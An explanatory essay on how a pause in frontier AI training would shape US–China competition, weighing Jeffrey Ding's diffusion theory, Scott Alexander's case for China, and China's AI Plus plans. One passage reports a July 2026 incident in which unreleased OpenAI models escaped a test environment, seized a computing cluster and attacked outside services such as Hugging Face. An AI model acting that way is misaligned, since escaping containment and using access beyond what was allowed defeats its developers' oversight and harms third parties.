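# AI adoption and the US–China balance during a pause in frontier training

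## What a training pause would stop and what it would leave running

A training pause is a halt, agreed or imposed, to training AI models more capable than those that already exist, while existing models stay in use. Researchers and executives have discussed such halts since at least 2023, mostly as a safety measure. A pause would also change how the United States and China compete, since their companies build nearly all of the most capable models. Each country would keep the models it already had and could keep using them in factories, ministries and armed forces. No mutual pause exists, so any statement about its effects is an inference from how the technology works and from what companies and governments have proposed so far.

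### Training, fine-tuning and inference

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. In the longest stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text throughout an enormous body of text, and the developer adjusts the parameters after each error. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from those parameters and uses far less data. Laboratories fine-tune models to follow instructions, and a hospital might fine-tune one on its own records. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards successful attempts, also comes after pretraining and now accounts for a good part of laboratories' progress.

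During a pause that froze models' parameters, people could still get better results from inference, which is running a trained model to do work without changing its parameters. Inference uses compute (chips and computing capacity), so a country's stock of chips limits how many copies of a model it can run at once and how long each copy can spend on a problem. Answers often improve when a model has more time or better software around it, such as access to a company's databases or a second copy that checks the first one's work.

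In practice, training and inference are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. The same chips can do both, and reinforcement learning uses much of its computation to generate attempts, which is inference. An inspector looking at a data center from outside might struggle to tell whether a company was serving customers or training a successor model. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, call the science of verifying such commitments nascent.

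### What each kind of limit would restrict

Pacing would slow the development of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, whereas a pause would stop it. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) defines pacing as "deliberately running frontier AI R&D below its maximum speed" while "continuing to deploy AI". His example is a cap on the compute that laboratories spend on research. More capable models would still arrive under such a cap, but later, and laboratories could use the leftover chips to serve customers.

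A looser rule would not restrict even research compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model, during which the company could not use that model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026) quotes the proposal at length in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Training would continue during the wait, and nothing in the quoted passage would keep customers from using the new model.

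The wait would probably not slow AI development much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the rule to a forecasting model in which AI speeds up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers kept working with the best AI already deployed, which was only slightly behind. The exact figures are only as reliable as the forecasting model, but the mechanism does not depend on it.

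| Activity | Full training pause | Cap on research compute | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a more capable model | Stops | Continues, more slowly | Continues |
| Reinforcement learning that raises general ability | Stops, if the rule counts it as training | Continues, within the cap | Continues |
| Fine-tuning an existing model for one firm or agency | Continues, if the rule exempts it | Continues, perhaps within the cap | Continues |
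| Using the newest model for AI research | Continues, with existing models only | Continues, within the cap | Stops until the wait ends |
| Running released models for customers and the state | Continues | Continues, probably with more chips | Continues |

The entries for a full pause follow from its definition, though two depend on how the rule is worded. A pause that banned all fine-tuning would hinder ordinary adoption, meaning the use of a technology by a particular firm, agency or military unit in its regular work. For example, a hospital could no longer adapt a model to its records. A pause that allowed all fine-tuning would let a laboratory keep raising an old model's abilities through reinforcement learning. A workable rule would presumably have to test what a model can do after fine-tuning, and the parties would have to agree on the tests.

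The industry has no agreed standard even for pacing. Leicht and Singer list several candidates: capability thresholds, the allocation of compute, or the split of a company's resources between deploying current models and developing new ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, called the term vague and proposed its own version, in which policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would push its compute and staff toward safety research, or toward inference and new applications. This version of pacing would partly be a policy to promote diffusion, the spread of adoption across an economy or state. A full training pause could also promote diffusion unintentionally, because chips barred from training new models could still run existing ones.

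### Which models count as existing

The definition of a training pause refers to models that "already exist", which is hard to pin down because laboratories hold models they have not released. The clearest evidence of this comes from an accident in July 2026. According to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

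Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). This deliberately lengthens the time between training and release. A release pause is nearly the opposite of a training pause, because it holds back the use of new models but, at least in principle, allows their training.

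Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in October and uses it only internally, and a pause begins on January 1. If "existing" means released, the laboratory can't release the model, and the public frontier stays where it was in December. If "existing" means trained, the laboratory can release the model in March, and the public will see AI improve during the pause. The second reading also gives every laboratory a reason to rush to finish its current training runs before January 1.

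The choice of reading could matter a good deal for the balance between the two countries. American laboratories lead by some months on public models. Outsiders don't know whether their lead on unreleased models is larger or smaller, and the two governments may not know either. A rule that allowed the use of every trained model would favor the country with more unreleased models in reserve. Allowing only released models would remove that advantage only if the rule also banned internal use of unreleased models and stopped companies from quietly giving them to their own governments. IFP warns that even without a pause, if AI takes over more of AI research, the gap between a company's internal models and those the public can use may widen, and power may concentrate in the company.

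### How the question became practical in 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the statement, and by mid-September it had nearly 1,400 signatures.

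In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

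Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) recalls that Washington called it a hoax, and Leicht and Singer report that President Trump had indicated he was not interested. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China.

Beijing also rejected the idea, and its Foreign Ministry dismissed the calls as fearmongering. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the state-run *Global Times*, Qi (2026) cited Chinese experts who said that the executives who wanted to slow down and the officials who refused a moratorium shared the aim of containing China and preserving American technological dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company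 would really slow down itself.

Amodei's text gives this reading some support. His offer to coordinate with China came with a demand to maintain export controls, and he presented pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. Ma's prediction now looks less accurate, since Anthropic later delayed its own training. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

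Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on September 24, less than two weeks after the essay, and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which says the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits". The White House did not define an incident, and it announced no limit on training and no slowdown. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

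The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement covers the use of AI and does not restrict training. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and in the same week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent.

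In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He asked instead for legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Parekh describes pacing as capability thresholds that would block the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security. This could become something like a pause, though for a particular model and until its developer catches up.

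Anthropic also acted on its own, adopting a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment and pushing the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Constantin reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". Häggström, who wants the company to stop altogether, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. OpenAI's interruptions have been less voluntary. Parrack notes that the company has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

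As of early December 2026, no treaty or national law in either country limits how capable a model a company may train. Amodei is still asking Congress for such a limit, Anthropic can end its experiment whenever it likes, and the agreements between the US and China cover incidents and military decisions. The proposals closest to adoption would slow research by weeks or months rather than stop it in both countries.

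A full pause is still worth considering because it would separate two ways a country can gain on its rival, building better models and making better use of the models it has. The two normally happen together, and observers find it hard to tell how much each contributes. A pause would prevent most gains from better models but would let countries keep expanding their use of existing ones. The question is whether adoption would then determine the balance of AI power between the United States and China.

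## The theory that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

The fullest argument that adoption determines national power comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) concludes that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread new technology through their whole economies. Those countries often did not lead in science or in the most celebrated new industries. Ding told Kuo (2025), in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, that technological leadership depends on how well a country connects places like Silicon Valley to places like Iowa City, where he grew up.

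If he is right, the more important part of the competition, spreading the technology, would continue during a training pause. But he based the theory on steam engines, machine tools and computers, which all kept improving as they spread.

### Leading-sector theory and Ding's alternative

Ding wrote his book to challenge leading-sector theory, the view that a country rises by dominating the new industries that a technological revolution creates. Those industries were cotton and steam engines around 1800, chemicals and electrical equipment around 1900, and consumer electronics in the 1980s. In *Research*, a summary of his work, Ding calls the theory the standard explanation of how technology changes the ranking of great powers. He disagrees with it about how a technology raises growth, when it does so, and which institutions help.

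On the leading-sector account, growth comes from the new industry itself. The country that innovates first holds something close to a monopoly, and the industry's profits and exports lift the rest of the economy. Ding thinks a single industry is too small for this. If chemicals make up 3 percent of an economy and the industry doubles its productivity, national output rises by about 3 percent. A technology that makes industries covering 60 percent of the economy just 10 percent more productive adds twice as much, although no single industry stands out. A monopoly on such a technology is also hard to keep. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024), a review of Ding's book in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, says that no country can monopolize AI.

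The timing also differs. A leading sector should matter most early, while the industry is growing fastest and rivals have not yet copied it. In Ding's account, the large gains arrive late, often decades after the invention, because thousands of firms first have to change how they work. A country that leads when a technology appears could therefore fall behind by the time those gains arrive.

The two theories also favor different institutions. A government that believed in leading sectors would fund advanced research, train a few outstanding experts and try to stop its best technology from leaking abroad. Ding would have governments train many ordinary engineers and support the technical associations that pass knowledge between firms. He thinks American AI policy follows the leading-sector model too closely, since officials concentrate on keeping China from acquiring advances.

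Both theories can fit the same case, because a country that invents a technology may also be the first to spread it. Only cases in which one country led the new industries and another spread the technology can test one theory against the other.

### From a general-purpose technology to national power

Ding's causal chain starts with a general-purpose technology, such as electricity. He told The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, that such technologies have room for continual improvement, have a wide variety of uses, and reach their full effect only when other technologies change along with them. For example, an AI model that reads medical scans saves a hospital little time until the hospital has digital records and its doctors have agreed on who checks the results.

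Because of that dependence on other changes, somebody has to adapt the technology to each trade. This requires skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, training and professional standards that produce many people able to apply a general-purpose technology. In a 2026 interview with the Swiss bank UBS, Ding described the kind of worker he has in mind for AI as a developer who can take an openly available model, fine-tune it on data from one industry and show how it would fit into a company's work. The model would usually be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Ding cares much more about how many such people a country has than about how good its best researchers are.

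Skill infrastructure must also standardize knowledge and pass it on. Ding's example is Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, which do applied research and bring engineering methods from universities to ordinary companies. Within a firm, the equivalent might be a common data format or a shared test for choosing between models. Without such links, a small manufacturer in the American Midwest or a county town in Qinghai can get nothing from its country's laboratories, even if they are excellent.

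With enough skilled people, adoption can spread from a few firms to whole sectors. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that essentially every sector of an economy is a potential user of a general-purpose technology. As adoption spreads, productivity rises, meaning the country produces more from the same labor and capital. If the country sustains this productivity growth for longer than its rivals, its economy becomes both larger and more efficient.

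The last step in the theory is that economic strength converts into military and other kinds of national power, as Ding argued to ChinaTalk, a podcast on technology and China. In testimony to a congressional commission, *Jeffrey Ding Testimony* (2023), he said that his analysis had less bearing on other ways in which states use science for influence, such as prestige, and that measures of innovation may be the right ones there. In separate work, he and the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe have argued that the military effects of general-purpose technologies are also broad and slow.

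Ding's chain describes economic power over the long run, which limits how well it applies to AI. A model that found weaknesses in a rival's computer networks could give a country power within weeks, without first raising productivity, and so would bypass most of the chain.

### The three historical cases

Ding tested the theories on three periods in which one great power overtook another or was expected to. For each, he asked whether the timing, the breadth of the gains and the institutions fitted leading-sector theory or his own. He also considered explanations based on foreign threats or on differences in how countries organize firms and markets ("varieties of capitalism").

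The earliest case is Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, roughly from 1780 to 1840. Leading-sector theory credits the industries in which British inventors excelled, above all cotton and steam, while Ding credits the spread of machinery across many industries. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable of reviews in the journal *Asia Policy* with a reply by Ding, discusses his evidence. British associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. Mechanics' institutes held lectures at night, when working people could attend.

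This case distinguishes between the theories less clearly than the others do, because Britain was strong both in the new industries and in spreading machinery. Ding told ECIPE that he was not offering a full explanation of Britain's rise. Historians also point to coal, trade and empire.

In the second industrial revolution, between about 1870 and 1914, the United States overtook Britain and took the lead in productivity. Leading-sector theory would have favored Germany, which dominated the chemical industry and had famous scientists and a much-admired system of scientific education. Ding attributes the American lead to machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal, and to the American practice of making interchangeable parts. Manufacturers of different goods could use the same tools and methods, and American colleges trained the mechanical engineers who installed them. According to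 Wei and Solingen, even in chemicals, where Germany had the star inventors, the United States gained by scaling up basic processes across many industries.

The two theories predict different winners here, and the result fits Ding's. But the United States also had a bigger home market and more natural resources than Germany, so diffusion may not fully explain the result.

The information revolution of the late twentieth century provides the clearest test. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new sectors, so leading-sector theory implied that Japan would overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding found that computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, while in Japan computerization changed services too little to raise productivity at scale. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity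 statistics, and the American productivity boom came only in the 1990s.

Ding traces the difference partly to software engineers. American universities built up computer science degrees and American companies could hire programmers from around the world, while Japanese employers recruited mostly within Japan. Wei and Solingen think the case strongly supports Ding because an expected event did not happen. But Japan's long stagnation has other explanations, which one of the reviewers emphasizes.

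Ding told Kuo that in all three periods several advanced economies competed for leadership in the breakthroughs themselves. Every serious competitor could get steam engines, machine tools or computers. The cases therefore offer little guidance on a technology that one country can withhold from another, or in which one country has a long lead.

Three cases cannot establish a general rule, so Ding added a statistical comparison of a larger group of countries. He found that countries with better skill infrastructure in software engineering had generally adopted computers more widely. This supports the link in his theory from skills to adoption, but does not test the links from adoption to productivity and power. Cause and effect could also run partly the other way, since a country with many computers has more reason to train programmers.

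### China's diffusion deficit

Ding applied the same reasoning to China before the book came out. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), an essay drawn from this work and published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, distinguishes innovation capacity from diffusion capacity. Innovation capacity is a state's ability to produce breakthroughs that are new to the world. Diffusion capacity is its ability to spread innovations through its economy. A country with much more innovation capacity than diffusion capacity has a diffusion deficit, and the usual measures of scientific strength will overrate it.

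Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, measured the gap between China's innovation capacity and its diffusion capacity using the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which compares 131 economies on dozens of indicators. China's rank averaged about 14th on the indicators he grouped under innovation and about 47th on those he grouped under diffusion.

He drew a comparison with the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Soviet scientists achieved a great deal, but Soviet industry was slow to take up new methods, so observers who looked only at the scientific achievements expected too much of the economy. The United States before 1914 was the opposite case, stronger than a count of its scientific breakthroughs would have suggested.

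The ranking is useful but crude. An average of ranks doesn't show how far apart the countries are, and a national figure hides differences within China, such as those between Shanghai and rural Gansu. The 2020 edition also predates the AI models companies now use. It measured how well China absorbed technology in general, which is only indirect evidence about AI.

Ding has since defended the conclusion with newer evidence in the interview with UBS, though he did not give a new ranking. He said that China significantly trailed the United States and other wealthy economies in cloud computing and in the basic digitization of business records. He added that Chinese companies were less willing to pay for AI subscriptions, which gave Chinese laboratories less reason to invest. Because the race is about diffusion, he said, "it would be very surprising for China to emerge as the leader."

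His newsletter has reported on one apparent Chinese success that faded. Early in 2025, Chinese hospitals and local governments seemed to be adopting models from the company DeepSeek very quickly. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*, which translates reporting by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, describes how they bought "all-in-one machines" that combined the hardware and a DeepSeek model in a single product. Some of the machines ran only distilled models, which are smaller and imitate the full version. Buyers could hardly update the software without replacing hardware, and most vendors wanted quick sales. Within four months the machines were out of fashion. The episode shows that counting installations can exaggerate adoption, though it concerns one product, and buyers may have moved on to something better.

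Ding does not think the American position is safe. He told UBS that the United States had a much larger margin for failure than China, but was restricting foreign students and withdrawing support from the universities and community colleges that produce its engineers. He believes these strengths helped it against Japan. He also worried that one serious AI accident could damage public trust and delay adoption for years, as safety fears did with nuclear power.

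### Objections from the *Asia Policy* roundtable

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, accepted much of the history but doubted that the theory could guide anyone today. Analysts can easily recognize a general-purpose technology once it has transformed an economy. Drezner argued that beforehand they cannot be sure whether AI or, say, green energy will turn out to be the general-purpose technology, and the two would probably need different institutions. Ding replied that prediction is imperfect but possible. He cited the economist Sergio Petralia, who counts how many technical fields have patents that use a technology's vocabulary. A technology that appears in many fields is more likely to be general-purpose.

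Drezner also objected that the gains take too long to interest politicians, who have little reason to prepare for a shift in power that begins decades before anyone can see it. Ding pointed to the training programs in the CHIPS and Science Act, the American law on semiconductors, as a long-term investment that Congress did make, though he added that the government still had to carry them out in full. He thought leaders could at least avoid harming themselves with policies such as turning away Chinese students who would add to the American supply of AI engineers. Beyond that, he wrote, his job was to find the answer, and leaders were responsible for putting it into practice.

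Two reviewers from the University of California, Irvine, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, found the account of institutions too vague. They wanted Ding to specify in advance which arrangements spread a technology well. Otherwise, a reader has to infer that a country had good skill infrastructure from the fact that diffusion succeeded. Ding conceded that he had not specified them. He wrote that the form had changed from the night lectures of the mechanics' institutes to degrees in computer science, while the function of widening the base of engineers had stayed the same. This is a fair description of the past, but it does not identify what a government should build for AI.

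Wei, Solingen and Drezner all said the theory leaves out politics. Diffusion creates losers, who may resist it, and governments sometimes block a technology deliberately. Wei and Solingen cite the effort by the Trump administration and Congress to stop renewable energy. Ding agreed that the matter needs more study. He noted that the benefits of diffusion are spread across many people, while a favored industry is a concentrated group that can lobby. As one line of inquiry, he suggested that decentralized systems might handle this imbalance better and might also respond faster when the demand for skills changes. He added that his theory at least shows which institutions scholars should try to explain.

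Wei and Solingen raised two further questions that Ding left largely unanswered. The first was whether a country that relies on foreign platforms and supply chains can control its own diffusion, an obvious worry for China, which has limited access to advanced chips. The second was whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If an AI model can do the work of the engineer who would have installed it, a shortage of engineers matters less, and so does the education system that trains them, which is central to Ding's theory. China's deficit might then shrink even if its schools did not improve. Some of the old obstacles would remain, however, because a model cannot digitize a hospital's paper records or persuade the staff to use them.

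David Kang, of the University of Southern California, explained the Japanese case more simply, arguing that Japan had too few people to match the American economy and that its leaders avoided the reforms it needed. Japan's economy grew by only about 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. China has about four times the American population and would need only a quarter of American output per person to match the size of the American economy. Kang also disputed Ding's argument using Ding's own figure that productivity gains produced 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007, which suggests that China had become good at using technology.

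Ding answered that total size is the wrong measure, because a large but poor country must spend much of its output on welfare and policing for its own people. He prefers an indicator from the political scientist Michael Beckley, who multiplies a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person. The results below use that measure for Ding's figures for Japan in the early 1990s and China in 2025, and for Kang's hypothetical. China's output per person is a rough estimate that assumes four times the American population.

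| Challenger, as a percentage of the US | GDP | GDP per person | Beckley's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, early 1990s | 71 | 85 | about 60 |
| China, 2025 | about 65 | about 16 | about 10 |
| China, if it matched US GDP | 100 | 25 | 25 |

So Japan was a much more serious challenger than Kang allows, and China has further to go. Kang also put the US population in the 1990s at 350 million, which is far too high. Ding's estimate that Japan had about half the American population is closer. But most of this dispute depends on whether one compares total output or output per person. A country that needs factories, soldiers or data centers in large numbers may care more about total output. Ding did not address the 78 percent figure directly. He noted that China remains far behind in its level of productivity, which is compatible with very fast growth from a low base.

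The Harvard historian Victor Seow asked who decides that a technology has spread. Governments define successful uptake and collect the figures, and they have reasons to exaggerate. Seow also thought the theory should cover upkeep. He retold a Russian story in which craftsmen fit horseshoes to a mechanical flea. The work is marvelous, but the flea can no longer dance. In the roundtable, Ding agreed that Seow's question was a good one, but the only measures he offered were for identifying general-purpose technologies.

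He gave a better answer in the later interview with UBS, where he recommended counting job advertisements for AI engineers in each sector and counting tokens. Tokens are the small units of text that models read and generate, and they show roughly how much organizations use the models. He would ignore surveys in which 90 percent of firms say they use AI, because respondents interpret the question differently and embellish their answers. He said that even token counts include wasteful and recreational use.

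### What the theory implies for a training pause

Ding does not mention a training pause in the roundtable or the 2026 interview, so applying his theory to one is an inference from his work rather than his own conclusion.

If the theory holds for AI, a pause would do little harm to either country for some time. Most of the economic value of a general-purpose technology comes from uses that firms have yet to develop, and they could keep developing them with existing models. Under leading-sector theory, the loss would be larger, especially for the United States. American laboratories earn part of their income from having the best model, and they keep that position by releasing a better one every few months, which a pause would prevent. If the pause covered only models more capable than any that already exist, Chinese laboratories could also keep training until they reached the American level.

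A turn to adoption would favor the country with the greater diffusion capacity, which Ding judges to be the United States, so China would not gain automatically. In his view, an American official who feared that a pause would hand China the advantage would be giving too much weight to the newest models and too little to engineers, cloud services and digital records.

History only partly supports this inference, because Ding defines general-purpose technologies partly by their continual improvement. The steam engines in British mills of the 1840s were much better than those of the 1780s, and computers improved enormously between Solow's joke and the boom that followed. During a pause, firms could still improve the software and working methods around a model. That might be enough to keep adoption growing, but we can't tell from Ding's evidence.

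Ding's mechanism works over decades, so a two-year pause would end long before adoption had changed the ranking of the two economies. The pause could still give one country a head start in training people and reorganizing firms, and that head start would remain valuable after frontier training resumed.

The prediction of an American advantage also depends on Ding's estimate of how well China spreads technology, which is easier to dispute than his theory. Someone could accept his account of steam engines and machine tools and still believe that China now spreads AI faster than the United States does. The theory would then imply that a pause favors China.

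## The case that a turn to adoption would favor China

Some analysts agree with Ding that adoption matters a great deal but expect China to be better at it. Scott Alexander lays out the argument in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He divides the AI race into compute, models and applications. Companies use compute to train models, and then they or their customers build applications on the models. Alexander puts the American lead in compute at about ten to one and thinks it carries over to models, whose quality depends mainly on training compute.

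The application layer consists of the products, machines and work processes built on AI models. Alexander thinks China is most likely to dominate there, especially in hardware. China already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure such as solar power and high-speed rail. He also expects its government to override worries about lost jobs or intellectual property that would slow American firms.

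In his account, Chinese leaders know this and plan around it. They expect to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then they accept weaker models, try to keep the gap to one or two years with smuggled chips and stolen American techniques, and put the models they have into factories, schools, robots and drones. China might then get more work out of its AI than America does, even though America's is smarter.

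Alexander, writing about safety regulation, argued that the testing and disclosure rules then under discussion would add only 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model, too little to affect the race. He worried more about laws that burden ordinary users of AI, such as Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, because those slow the application layer. He mentioned a pause only briefly, noting that most people who want one want it to bind China too.

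Applying his argument to a pause is therefore an inference, though a small one. A pause would freeze the model layer, where America leads, but not the application layer, where China hopes to win. It might also erase the American lead in models, if the rule let Chinese laboratories catch up with the best existing model. That gap may be small. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of the US–China competition, cites an estimate by the Chinese company DeepSeek that its V4 model trailed the frontier by about three to six months, much less than Alexander's figure of one or two years.

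This inference is incomplete, however, because compute would still matter too. JPMorganChase notes that serving millions of users over a model's lifetime can take more computing than building it. America would thus keep its lead in compute, one of the two layers that remained active, so the case for China holds only if its advantage in applications outweighs that lead.

### The AI Plus initiative

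Alexander based his account of Chinese strategy mostly on personal conversations, but official documents support a good deal of it. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). "AI Plus" means AI plus a sector, such as manufacturing or health care. The initiative covers science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance, and global cooperation. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and it wants China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035. The five-year plan for 2026–30 calls for fully implementing the initiative, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026).

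The economic purpose is to raise productivity while the workforce shrinks, as the consultancy Trivium China explains in *The AI Plus initiative*. Much of the State Council's text addresses obstacles that keep ordinary firms from using AI. The Council calls for shared datasets, AI training for workers, rules that tolerate failed experiments, and national pilot bases where companies can test an AI system before they install it. China now has more than 30 of these bases, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). One under construction in Jinan will work on industrial software, and its managers plan 20 demonstration projects that other firms can copy.

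The State Council does not pay for most of this itself. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan (2025), a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the method "call-and-response". Leaders in Beijing announce that a technology is a priority. Local officials, who can expect faster promotion if they help, look for ways to support it, and companies and investors follow the subsidies. After a similar national AI plan in 2017, a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund, and a district police bureau in Beijing bought software for tracking people on camera. Sheehan thinks many such projects are wasteful, but he watched the 2017 campaign and an earlier one for the internet up close, and believes that both sped up their industries.

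The response to AI Plus has followed the same pattern. The planning agency soon issued a plan for energy, and the education ministry later published an *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other central bodies wrote the most detailed one for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). That plan encourages local governments to give firms vouchers for computing or model use. In October, MIIT added a plan for the software industry, which the trade site ChinaTechNews covered in *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

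Provinces and cities have also set goals, often for the devices they want to manufacture. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2025) set such goals in an action plan for smart devices, and China Electronics News (2026), a trade newspaper, describes similar plans in Zhejiang and Shandong.

| Plan | Target | What the target counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus, national | Above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | "Penetration" of smart devices and agents, without a definition | State Council |
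| AI in manufacturing | By 2027: 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets, 500 typical uses, 1,000 benchmark firms | Products, and firms that officials select as models | MIIT |
| AI in software | By 2028: AI development platforms at more than 20,000 software firms, 100 flagship agents | Firms that have a tool, and products | ChinaTechNews |
| Shanghai, smart devices | By 2027: an industry above 300 billion yuan; at least 10 million each of AI computers, AI phones and newer AI devices | Size of the industry and number of devices | Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization |
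| Zhejiang, AI devices | By 2027: revenue above 500 billion yuan | Sales by larger manufacturers | China Electronics News |
| Shandong, AI devices | In 2026: revenue of about 400 billion yuan | Sales | China Electronics News |

Hardly any of these targets measure how much work people do with AI. Shanghai could meet its goal by making phones and selling them in Europe. A factory can become a benchmark firm even if neighboring factories change nothing.

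The national target is the hardest to interpret. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, notes in *Intelligent everything* that China has given no guidance on how to measure penetration. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China releases AI Plus policy*, took the figure to mean that 70 percent of people in China would use AI daily. China Electronics News (2025) gave connected cars, AI phones and smart-home appliances as examples of the devices the target covers. Sheehan asked several people, some with a Chinese legal or policy background, whether the percentages covered the six fields or the whole economy. Their answers varied, and he concluded that nobody could measure the target anyway.

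The target is much harder to meet under some of these readings than others. If a phone with an AI chip counts, China might reach 70 percent just because people replace their old phones. If the target means AI agents at work throughout the economy, Sheehan seems right to call it borderline impossible. New national standards, also described in China Electronics News, grade how intelligent a device is. They would help officials count devices but not learn how owners use them.

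Chinese officials already report that AI penetration in key industries has passed 80 percent, a planning agency figure that Xinhua cited on December 1, 2026. The Xinhua article does not define penetration either, so a factory with one camera that checks for faults might count. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German research institute MERICS, proposes the better test of whether each worker in an industry produces more.

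Arcesati and Sheehan both regard the percentages as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts. The percentages can serve that purpose without being measurable, so their vagueness is a bigger problem for anyone trying to judge the policy than for the policy itself. The documents are therefore good evidence of what Beijing wants, but poor evidence that China is ahead in using AI.

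### Good-enough models and physical industry

Beijing concentrates on applications partly because resources are scarce. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, congressional testimony published by the Brookings Institution, Kyle Chan (2026) said that Chinese laboratories have fewer chips and less capital than their American rivals. They therefore put much of their research into getting more from less computing. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each piece of text. Some laboratories also store the parameters in a less precise number format, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run, though too little precision makes its answers worse. American laboratories use these methods too, but Chan thinks they are more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

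JPMorganChase argues that for most jobs, a model that is 90 percent as capable and far cheaper will beat one that few customers can afford. A lower price brings more users, whose data and feedback help developers improve the products. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes a similar theory to Beijing in *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. In this theory, models built for particular industries would bring economic gains sooner than frontier research, and China could use those gains to pay for better models and data centers later.

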